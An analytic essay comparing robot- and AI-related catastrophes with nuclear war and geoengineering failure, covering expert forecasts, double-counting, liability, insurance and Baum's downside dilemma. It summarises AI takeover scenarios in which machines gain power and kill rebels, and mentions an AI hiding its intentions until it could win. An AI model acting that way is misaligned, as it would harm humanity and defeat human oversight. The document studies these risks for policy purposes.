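- In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do nearly all valuable work. They also become the main buyers of goods, and people lose most of their economic and political power.
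- Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farms. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution that does not affect machines gets worse. Machines kill the people who rebel, and most of the others starve within a few years.

The dates are almost certainly too early. Two percent of a city of 10 million would be about 200,000 robots, several times the number that companies are likely to ship worldwide in 2026. But the argument depends on each step being attractive to the people who take it, not on the dates. The early steps plainly are attractive, since businesses want cheaper labour and voters might well prefer a politician whose AI adviser improved the economy.

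The later steps are much harder to believe. People would have to give robots votes and property, then keep to those rules while their own food ran out. Governments already stockpile grain and protect farmland from more profitable uses because they fear hunger. They would also have time to change course, since incomes would fall for many years. Critch and Tsimerman answer that by the time people protested, robots would outnumber them and hold most of the political power. This could happen only if people had already given up control of both the police and the legislature. Laws that kept land, votes and the ability to shut down machines in human hands would stop the scenario long before anyone starved.

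Baum describes a similar path, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems until removing them would cause great suffering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to active scenarios in which a system works to escape human control. A passive scenario doesn't require the AI system to deceive people or want power, but it does require robots, because an economy without them would soon stop working if it let its people starve.

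Robots could also make a catastrophe more likely while people were still in charge. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies run their own mines and factories, become independent of the states around them and end up at war with their governments. One company then has its robots build a secret laboratory and releases a deadly disease. In a third, automation lets countries manage without foreign trade, so they have less to lose from fighting each other, and automated drone forces turn a small border violation into a world war. A government at war today needs millions of people to keep working and usually needs imports as well, and robots would weaken both restraints.

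## How the three kinds of catastrophe compare

Robot-related catastrophe, nuclear war and geoengineering failure overlap. A nuclear war that automation made more likely would belong to the first two categories, and most of its victims might die of starvation rather than be killed directly by robots. Robot-related catastrophe also covers events as different as a drone massacre and an AI takeover, so a single death toll or probability for it would mean little.

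### Five catastrophes on the same criteria

The table has separate rows for three robot-related catastrophes. The probability for AI takeover comes from experts' forecasts of any AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, so it includes disasters such as AI-designed diseases and excludes a takeover that kills few people.

| Catastrophe | Worst plausible deaths | Yearly probability | Speed of onset | Warning time | Reversibility | Must anyone intend it? | Evidence |
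|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war from any cause | 5 to 6 billion, mostly from famine | 0.1 to 1% for a war of any size | Hours for the attacks, one to two years for the famine | Tens of minutes for missiles, perhaps months for a crisis | The climate recovers over a decade or so | Somebody must order a launch, perhaps by mistake | Good on explosions, disputed on smoke, poor on probability |
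| Nuclear war triggered by a machine | The same | An unknown part of the figure above | The same | The same, but the warning may be false | The same | No | False alarms, war games, a few attacks on nuclear forces |
| Drone war | Millions | No good estimate | Hours for a surprise attack, years for a war | Years, if someone must first build billions of drones | The killing ends when the drones stop | Almost certainly | Good on production and prices, almost none on mass killing |
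| AI takeover | Everyone, though it might kill few | About 0.03 to 0.14% | Days to decades | Perhaps none | None, by definition | No human has to | Laboratory tests, minor incidents, arguments |
| Geoengineering failure | Unknown, and probably highest alongside another disaster | Zero now; 0.1 to 1% for an interruption once a programme exists | Months to about ten years | Months | High, if injections restart within months | No | Good on temperature, almost none on how survivors would cope |

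In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) write that a country might detect nuclear missiles only tens of minutes before they hit, though with luck it could notice an enemy's preparations months or years earlier.

Warning of a catastrophe helps only if people can act on it. Months of warning would not help a geoengineering programme if its runways had been destroyed. A president with 20 minutes' warning of a nuclear attack can do little except decide whether to believe the warning system, so a faulty machine is especially dangerous in that situation. Signs of an AI takeover might appear years ahead, but people could easily disagree about what they meant.

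Nobody can cause a geoengineering failure today, because the programme does not exist. Deciding never to build it would keep the probability at zero, but the world would still face the warming it could have masked. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the danger that remains after accounting for the benefits of its source and any safety measures. The concept is also useful for AI, but much less so for a drone massacre, which has no benefits to weigh against the deaths.

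### RAND's assessment of six hazards

In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND reviewed the published research on six hazards for the Department of Homeland Security.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over the next decade | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, but by an unknown amount | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
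| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Increasing | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Rapid climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing | Robust for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for global devastation | Constant or decreasing | Geological record and telescope observations |
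| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear what they do globally |

Willis and colleagues described how each disaster might unfold and where people could intervene, rather than ranking the hazards by probability. They thought that comparing such different hazards mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Craters and old lava provide some basis for estimating how often asteroids hit and supervolcanoes erupt, but nuclear war depends on human decisions, and AI has never caused a global catastrophe.

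Besides deaths, they also counted damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of societies and the loss of human capabilities, such as control over one's surroundings. Counting these other harms matters most for AI takeover, which might kill few people.

The assessment has no separate entry for robots and covers geoengineering mainly as a possible remedy for climate change. According to the assessment's chapter on AI, AI differs from the other hazards because it has no physical effect by itself and mainly amplifies them, "like pouring gas on a fire". That is true of software, but an armed drone does have a physical effect. Amplification is a much better description of machine-triggered nuclear war, because the warheads do the damage and the machine makes their use more likely.

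In 2024, Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years. This judgement deserves less weight now because models have since become far better at hacking and at long tasks. Willis and colleagues were also judging the evidence, and they warn that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability.

### What experts and forecasters have predicted

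In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19 percent, and the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 1 percent. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that new technologies accounted for most of that 19 percent. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including one in ten from AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction or something equally bad.

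These older surveys mostly concern extinction or equally bad outcomes, so they provide little information about lesser catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about both extinction and lesser catastrophes. Specialists gave nuclear war an 8 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 4 percent. For extinction through nuclear war, the figures were 0.55 and 0.074 percent. Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe far more likely than extinction, but the specialists' figure for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'.

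The most useful current figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. With slow AI progress until 2030, the median expert estimates were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, they were 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 2 and 10 percent estimates equal roughly 0.03 and 0.14 percent a year.

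In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Progress in late 2026 looks closer to the rapid scenario for mental tasks and closer to the slow one for physical tasks, since humanoid robots still do little ordinary work. Neither set of forecasts quite fits, because software is far ahead of robots.

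The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such a disaster a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

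*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for catastrophe. It draws on three rounds of questions to 272 experts in late 2025, who could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5 percent. Even with practical precautions, the experts put five risks above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks.

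The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. A threshold of 10 percent of humanity means 830 million deaths. Quoting the higher percentages next to an estimate for nuclear winter therefore compares very different events.

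The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security specialists, also describes urgent concern about AI in nuclear systems. But their level of concern doesn't show how much AI changes the probability of war.

### Counting the same war twice

If a faulty warning system starts a nuclear war, that war falls under both nuclear war and robot-related catastrophe, so adding the two totals counts its victims twice.

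Adding up the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues can be misleading because the categories overlap. Suppose 18 of them each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and the other six each have a 5 percent chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89 percent. But Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance implied by the experts' answers is therefore probably lower than 89 percent, though nobody can calculate it from the separate figures.

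The 2026 forecasts have a similar problem. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. That seems to leave about 5 percent for everything else, yet the specialists of 2022 gave nuclear war alone 8 percent. These were different people answering at different times, and medians need not add up, but overlap between the causes is probably part of the explanation. Some forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. The two groups could expect the same events but attribute different shares of the risk to AI.

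It helps to ask how much the risk would fall without the machine, instead of which category a war belongs to. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.5 percent without automation, automation raises it by one fifth, and the war would kill 2 billion people. All these numbers are invented. The risk rises to 0.6 percent, and the expected toll attributable to automation is

(0.006 − 0.005) × 2 billion = 2 million deaths a year.

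The expected toll of nuclear war as a whole is 12 million a year, including those 2 million.

Counting every war in which a machine made a mistake would also give the wrong answer. Suppose machine errors help to start a third of the wars, so that the risk of such a war is 0.2 percent a year, and that human staff would have made the same mistake in half of those cases. These wars would have an expected toll of 4 million deaths a year, but removing the machines would prevent only 2 million of them.

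Some deaths also have two causes, and removing either would prevent them. Plans to launch missiles within minutes of a warning make a false alarm more dangerous, whether a person or a machine raises it. Suppose that removing automation would cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.6 to 0.5 percent, removing the rapid-launch plans would cut it to 0.4 percent, and removing both would cut it to 0.35 percent. The first reform alone would prevent 2 million expected deaths a year and the second alone 4 million, but both together would prevent 5 million. Adding the separate figures counts 1 million deaths twice, because those deaths come from wars that need both causes.

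### How the ranking changes with the assumptions

The next table compares four robot-related contributions under two sets of invented assumptions. The geoengineering figures include only the extra deaths from termination shock, not those from whatever disaster stopped the aircraft.

| Contribution | Assumptions A | Expected deaths a year | Assumptions B | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
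| Automation makes nuclear war likelier | Adds 0.1% a year, 2 billion deaths | 2 million | Adds 0.02% a year, 2 billion deaths | 400,000 |
| AI takeover | 0.01% a year, 8.3 billion deaths | 830,000 | 0.1% a year, 8.3 billion deaths | 8.3 million |
| Drone massacre | 1% a year, 2 million deaths | 20,000 | 1% a year, 2 million deaths | 20,000 |
| Automated geoengineering fails | 0.01% a year, 100 million deaths | 10,000 | 0.1% a year, 1 billion deaths | 1 million |

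Under assumptions A, automation in nuclear war ranks first and geoengineering last. Under assumptions B, takeover ranks first, geoengineering second and nuclear automation third. The only change to the nuclear row is the risk without automation, which falls from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, still within the usual range of estimates. Drones rank near the bottom under both sets of assumptions, because even a terrible massacre would kill far fewer people than a nuclear famine.

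An AI takeover that killed everyone would match the 2 million expected deaths a year from nuclear automation if its probability were about 0.024 percent a year, or 2.4 percent per century. People who accept the other numbers but think such a takeover is more likely than that should rank it first. The experts' forecast of 0.14 percent a year, which assumes rapid progress, doesn't settle the ranking because expected deaths also depend on how many people each AI catastrophe kills. The forecast implies about 1.2 million expected deaths a year if each catastrophe kills 10 percent of humanity, but nearly 12 million if each one kills everyone.

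If automation instead reduced the risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.4 percent a year, it would save 2 million expected lives a year. Nobody has measured whether automation raises or lowers the risk. Better estimates of the death toll would help much less, since raising the toll from 2 billion to 6 billion only triples the result.

### Baum's argument about uncertainty

*Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) argues that uncertainty about a hazard's severity is a reason to rank it higher, even before anyone has proved it dangerous. A hazard counts as a global catastrophic risk if there is more than a negligible chance that its severity, *S*, exceeds some threshold, *T*. The less people know about *S*, the wider the range of possible values, and the more likely it is that some of them lie above *T*.

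Suppose the best estimate of a disaster's death toll is 400 million and the threshold for a global catastrophe is 830 million. If the possible tolls follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 million, the chance of passing the threshold is about 1 in 120,000. If the standard deviation is 200 million, the chance is about 1 in 60. Doubling the uncertainty makes a global catastrophe about 2,000 times more likely, even though the best estimate is the same.

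Baum concludes from this that a hazard should count as a global catastrophic risk until those who want to dismiss it show that it could pass the threshold only in negligibly rare cases. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* is about ordinary global warming, but the reasoning applies to any hazard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that an AI threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

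The history of nuclear winter research supports Baum's approach. In 1983 a simple model predicted that temperatures in some regions could fall by up to 35°C, and later three-dimensional models of the atmosphere reduced that estimate to about 10°C. Better research made the danger look smaller, but not small enough to dismiss. Baum also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1992 observation that no scientific principle makes every alarming possibility turn out to be harmless.

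The argument has limits. When the best estimate is already above the threshold, more uncertainty lowers the probability of a global catastrophe. This applies to the largest nuclear war, where doubts about the smoke mainly give reason to hope that fewer people would starve. The burden of proof could also become impossible to meet, because people can invent frightening stories faster than anyone can refute them. Baum allows policymakers to ignore risks that are many orders of magnitude less probable than others, but identifying those risks requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

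Baum's argument is strongest for AI takeover, where the possible death toll runs from almost nobody to everybody. It also supports taking seriously a double catastrophe of nuclear winter and termination shock, since no one has modelled the two together. It is weaker for drones acting alone, because factory output and flying range put fairly firm limits on the damage. But the argument only helps to decide which hazards count as global catastrophic risks. As Baum notes, two hazards can have equal claims to that label and still differ greatly in size.

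### The objection that these numbers are guesses

Many people think calculating with such figures is pointless. Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three reasons why probabilities in this field are weak: some events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several dangers that affect one another. A catastrophic nuclear war started by a machine has all three problems. An answer such as 2 million deaths a year can look precise even though somebody made up every number behind it.

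One reply is that forecasters can test themselves on questions whose answers will be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This is weak support for their predictions about 2100, since skill at predicting the next three years may not extend to the next 80. It also gives no reason to prefer one group's forecasts of nuclear extinction, where the two groups differ so much.

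A better reply is that governments have to choose anyway. A government that spends heavily on missile defence and almost nothing on testing its warning software has already judged the two risks, even if it never wrote down a number. Writing the numbers down lets others find the weak ones. In the example, they would soon see that the result depends heavily on one nearly unsupported assumption, that automation raises the risk by a fifth.

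Some choices also remain sound when the estimates behind them are badly wrong. Suppose better testing of warning software would halve the 2 million expected deaths a year attributed to automation. If that figure is 100 times too high, the testing would still save 10,000 expected lives a year, enough to justify a large budget. A ban on all automation in warning systems is much riskier, because it would make nuclear war more likely if automation actually prevents false alarms.

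## Why decisions and laws must come before the catastrophe

Testing warning software helps only if somebody does it before the war. Accident law mostly acts after someone is hurt, when a court decides who should pay, and the prospect of paying makes others more careful. White and Baum think this is good enough for existing robots but useless against a global catastrophe, which would leave no legal system to impose liability. They conclude that the law has to work through precautions taken beforehand.

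### Robots that courts can already deal with

White and Baum find that existing law, or minor variations of it, can handle their examples from medical technology, drones and consumer robots. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes the main American liability rules. People must take reasonable care not to injure others, so a hobbyist who carelessly flies a drone into a crowd is liable for negligence. A company that sells a defective product is liable even if it was careful, which would cover a surgical robot whose arm jerks because of a design fault. Similar strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, and courts might extend that rule to AI agents.

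Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, more than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues set as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Courts and insurers can handle this harm because the deaths come a few at a time and thousands of separate drivers and insurers share the cost. Weil and colleagues expect blame to shift from drivers to manufacturers as cars begin to drive themselves, but the claims would still arrive gradually, from separate crashes.

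*Liability for robots I legal challenges* disputes that robots fit so easily, pointing out that the economic theory of accident law assumes at least two human actors, an injurer and a victim. Its companion paper proposes a new regime that combines negligence with strict liability for manufacturers. Both are old forms of liability, so the proposal looks more like one of White and Baum's variations than a refutation.

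Liability would be harder to settle for robots that merited legal personhood, because a court could then hold the robot itself liable. White and Baum suggest borrowing from the law on harm done by animals, but lawmakers would also need a new test for which robots count as persons. A robot that owns nothing cannot pay damages, so its maker could avoid paying by having the robot declared a person. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring robot persons to carry insurance or by keeping the maker liable as well.

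### When courts survive but nobody can pay

White and Baum's claim about catastrophe is plainly right for extinction but too strong for a disaster that kills 10 percent of humanity. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and within a few years royal justices were enforcing new wage laws. After a pandemic or a distant nuclear war, many countries would probably still have judges, records and police.

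The survivors could therefore sue, but they would recover almost nothing, because no company is worth more than a tiny fraction of the damages. At a modest $1 million per death, 830 million deaths come to $830 trillion, or about seven years of the world's economic output.

This also weakens the incentive to be careful beforehand. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm in dollars, and *A* the most that the company and its insurers can pay. The company's expected bill is

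*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars could make a disaster of this size less likely by 0.01 percentage points. That would be worth 83 billion dollars to everybody else but only 100 million to the company, so it wouldn't spend more than that. A safety measure that cut the death toll from 830 million to 83 million would be worth nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. Beyond that level of harm, the company has no financial reason to prevent more.

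Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Criminal law partly avoids this problem, since a bankrupt executive can still go to prison. In autumn 2026, several American senators from both parties pushed for criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison might deter people who expect to survive the disaster and face trial, but it would do little to deter those who believe their product is safe, as people who build dangerous things often do.

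For military robots, legal immunity may be a bigger obstacle to compensation than money. If faulty warning software started a nuclear war, the obvious defendant would be a government, and governments are largely immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. American law also protects many contractors who built what the military specified. Ordinary insurance policies exclude war. Liability law is therefore least useful for machine-triggered nuclear war and drone massacres, and somewhat more useful for AI companies and operators of geoengineering aircraft.

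### Insurance on the nuclear power model

Nuclear power offers a possible answer, because reactor accidents can also cost more than any operator could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover in the United States. Ordinary insurers pay the first 500 million dollars or so, the reactor industry collectively pays about 13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists similar layers under the Paris Convention, a treaty used mainly in Europe: at least 700 million euros from private insurance, 500 million from the national government and 300 million from the member states together.

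*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the model to companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue suppliers or customers instead. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

Even without a legal cap on its liability, a company's payments are limited by bankruptcy. If lawmakers set a cap well above what the company owns and require the company to insure the difference, victims get more than they would without a cap. Trout thinks a cap far above 200 billion dollars would make companies do less without making them more careful.

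The companies that push ahead fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory insurance makes them pay a premium every year, before any accident, based on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Disasters are too rare for accident statistics to help, so insurers would have to study how one might happen and inspect the companies. American nuclear insurers already do this. The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

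This reply is convincing for accidents of the size that insurers can imagine paying for. The table shows what happens as the toll rises.

| Source of money | Total | Per death if 1 million die | Per death if 830 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention minimums | €1.5 billion | €1,500 | €1.80 |
| First two American nuclear layers | $13.5 billion | $13,500 | $16 |
| A cap of $200 billion | $200 billion | $200,000 | $240 |

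*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that capping liability does not limit the actual harm. Government compensation doesn't solve this either, because a government that has lost a tenth of its taxpayers has more urgent uses for its money.

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the classic conditions for an insurable risk, and a global catastrophe does not meet that condition. Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of them on the same day. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI even for losses of ordinary size. Companies may also take less care if they expect the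 government to rescue them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether leading AI companies could become so important to the economy or national security that a government would feel forced to rescue them after a disaster.

Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that AI companies form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, to enforce safety standards and investigate incidents. Each member would then have a financial stake in the others' safety. This might work well among a handful of rivals who understand one another's technology better than any inspector does.

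### Charging for a disaster in advance

Two proposals try to make companies pay for disasters too large to insure. In the first, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where compensation would be impossible. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, a penalty added to compensation. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, the court would make the company pay an additional amount for the disaster that did not happen.

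The charge depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would cost 1 trillion dollars and a certain kind of failure produces 100 near misses per disaster. Charging an extra 10 billion dollars for each near miss then recovers the full expected cost, and a large company could pay that. For the 830-trillion-dollar disaster, the same charge would be enough only if there were 83,000 near misses per catastrophe. If there were 100, the charge for each would have to be 8.3 trillion dollars, which would again bankrupt the defendant.

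Some dangers may give no warning. In a piece published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil acknowledges that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if near misses are unlikely. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could win would pose such a risk.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises other objections to Weil's plan. The damages Weil proposes would be unprecedented and might violate constitutional protections, courts would guess erratically about which accidents were near misses, and companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government fee that a developer would pay each time it trained a very large model, with a higher fee for models that experts considered more dangerous. This fee would improve on the one in the American nuclear scheme, which was based on a plant's maximum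 power output and so gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely.

Developers know the most about the danger but have a reason to understate it. Trout therefore suggests a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how other experts will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predict on average that 10 percent of the group will put a certain risk above 1 percent, and 25 percent actually do, those 25 percent get a bonus. This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so an expert's sincere answer is the one most likely to exceed the group's prediction. Most of the experts would have to be independent of the developers, and developers that colluded would pay heavy fines.

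A fee of this kind would work as a tax on danger, and it does not need a court, a solvent defendant or even a survivor. The right amount is hard to set, though, because expert estimates of AI risk easily differ by a factor of 100. A one in 100,000 chance of the 830-trillion-dollar disaster would justify a fee of 8.3 billion dollars, while a one in 1,000 chance would justify 830 billion, which amounts to a ban. The survey can get people to answer honestly, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Trout also notes that governments are judgment-proof against extinction, so protecting the public budget gives them no reason to set the fee high enough.

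### Baum's great downside dilemma

Even a perfect fee would not settle whether to build the technology. In 2014 Baum called this choice the great downside dilemma. People can use a technology that would greatly improve their lives and risk a catastrophe that might end civilisation, or they can do without it and bear the harms it would have relieved. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which most people would refuse but someone ill and broke might accept.

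The first example is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. Their calculations showed that the fireball would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They considered the danger exceptionally small, but still ended their written analysis by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". That report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, so the people who approved the test relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

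More than 2,000 later nuclear tests have confirmed that they were right. It is less clear how much risk they would have accepted. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that the limit had been about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, disputed the story. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later, so the risk is harder to accept than it might seem when compared with an invasion of Japan, which the bomb was supposed to make unnecessary.

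A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The atmospheric calculation had a larger margin of safety, but the people who made it could not completely rule out a similar mistake. If they had made one, no law could have helped afterwards. A few people also made the decision in secret, without consulting the other 2.3 billion people in the world.

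Geoengineering poses the dilemma over a longer period. Without it, some regions could become so hot and humid that people cannot cool themselves by sweating. Baum puts that limit at a wet-bulb temperature (a measure combining heat and humidity) of 35°C. But geoengineering risks termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if it stopped abruptly. Baum suggests that civilisation might survive the worst of ordinary warming but collapse after termination shock. If so, it might be best not to use geoengineering, however painful the warming became and however unlikely an abrupt stop was.

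That last step goes too far because it assumes that abstaining is completely safe for civilisation, when severe warming could also lead to wars and famines. If both choices carry some risk of collapse, people have to compare the two probabilities, and a sufficiently unlikely stop would no longer be reason enough to abstain. Baum's recommendation to lower emissions is better supported, because lower emissions reduce both the warming people would suffer without geoengineering and the warming that would return if it stopped.

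### A coin toss for the human race

For artificial general intelligence, Baum imagines a system with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population with no loss in quality of life. With 8.3 billion people alive now, the expected population is

0.5 × 16.6 billion + 0.5 × 0 = 8.3 billion,

exactly the same as without the system. Baum asks whether humanity should therefore be indifferent, and whether a 51 percent chance of success would be enough to go ahead.

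Many people would refuse the gamble, with good reason. It gives everyone now alive a 50 percent chance of being killed. The extra 8.3 billion people would gain their lives, but it is hard to say that not building the system wrongs them, since they would then never exist. Someone who puts the interests of existing people first would need a much better offer, such as an end to disease and poverty.

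Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. If the population doubled for only one of the next 1,000 generations, the gamble would cut the expected number of future lives almost in half. It would leave that number unchanged only if every later generation were also twice as large.

Following a rule that recommends this gamble every time it comes up will almost certainly kill everyone, even though the expected population keeps rising. Suppose people accept the 51 percent version ten times in a row. Each round raises the expected population by 2 percent, so after ten rounds it is about 22 percent higher. But the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The expected population is high because the population would be enormous in the unlikely case that people survived.

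Baum adds a case that looks more favourable to launching. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. If success would remove all the other dangers, launching raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent.

This comparison leaves out the option to wait. Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from the system to 25 percent, while other dangers have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, or about 68 percent. These numbers are invented, and research might achieve much less, but the gamble is attractive only if waiting would not improve the odds. Baum also points out that people take greater risks when they are desperate, so reducing poverty and the danger of war would make a reckless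 launch less tempting.

### Technologies with no launch day

The obvious objection is that there seems to be no moment at which to apply Baum's dilemma to robots, because nobody decides whether humanity should have them. The first nuclear test was a single event, but robots arrive through many separate decisions, such as when a warehouse buys ten, a hospital leases two or an army orders a thousand more drones.

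The objection is right about how the risk builds up. Suppose the world buys 100 million general-purpose robots, and together they create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 830 million people. That is 8.3 million expected deaths, or about one for every 12 robots. Each buyer gets all the profit from a robot but bears only about one part in 8.3 billion of the danger, so buying makes sense for each customer even if the robots together do far more harm than good. Baum identified part of this problem in 2014, noting that nuclear weapons need exotic materials, but general AI could grow out of ordinary computers and commercial software that people would be very reluctant to give up.

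One advantage of gradual spread is that people learn from early accidents. Courts and insurers work best when harms are frequent and small. But learning from accidents doesn't help with a latent danger, such as automated grain ports that work well until a war.

Another problem with the objection is that many large decisions remain. A manufacturer can change the behaviour of every robot it has sold with one software update, which is much closer to a launch than any sale is. A general decides whether a weapon may fire without approval. A government decides whether warning software is put into use, whether a power company may dismiss the last people able to run the grid by hand, and whether machines may own land. Governments can therefore face the dilemma in smaller pieces. They can refuse one piece without giving up robots altogether, but no single piece looks important enough to stop.

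### The precautions that exist in late 2026

| Danger | Main precautions | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Treaties against the spread and testing of weapons, hotlines, notice of missile tests | No treaty caps the American and Russian arsenals or covers warning software |
| Geoengineering failure | A ban on hostile use, a non-binding request for restraint, some national and state measures | No rules on keeping a programme running or ending it slowly |
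| Autonomous weapons | The general laws of war, and talks until 2028 | No treaty on the weapons themselves |
| Dangerous AI systems | European safety rules, a few state laws, American liability law | Military systems are mostly exempt |

Nuclear arms control has the longest record and shows that precautions can work before a catastrophe happens. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, partly because of treaties. Many of the measures followed crises, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But even treaties can lapse, as New START did, and the pledges to keep nuclear use under human control are weaker than treaties.

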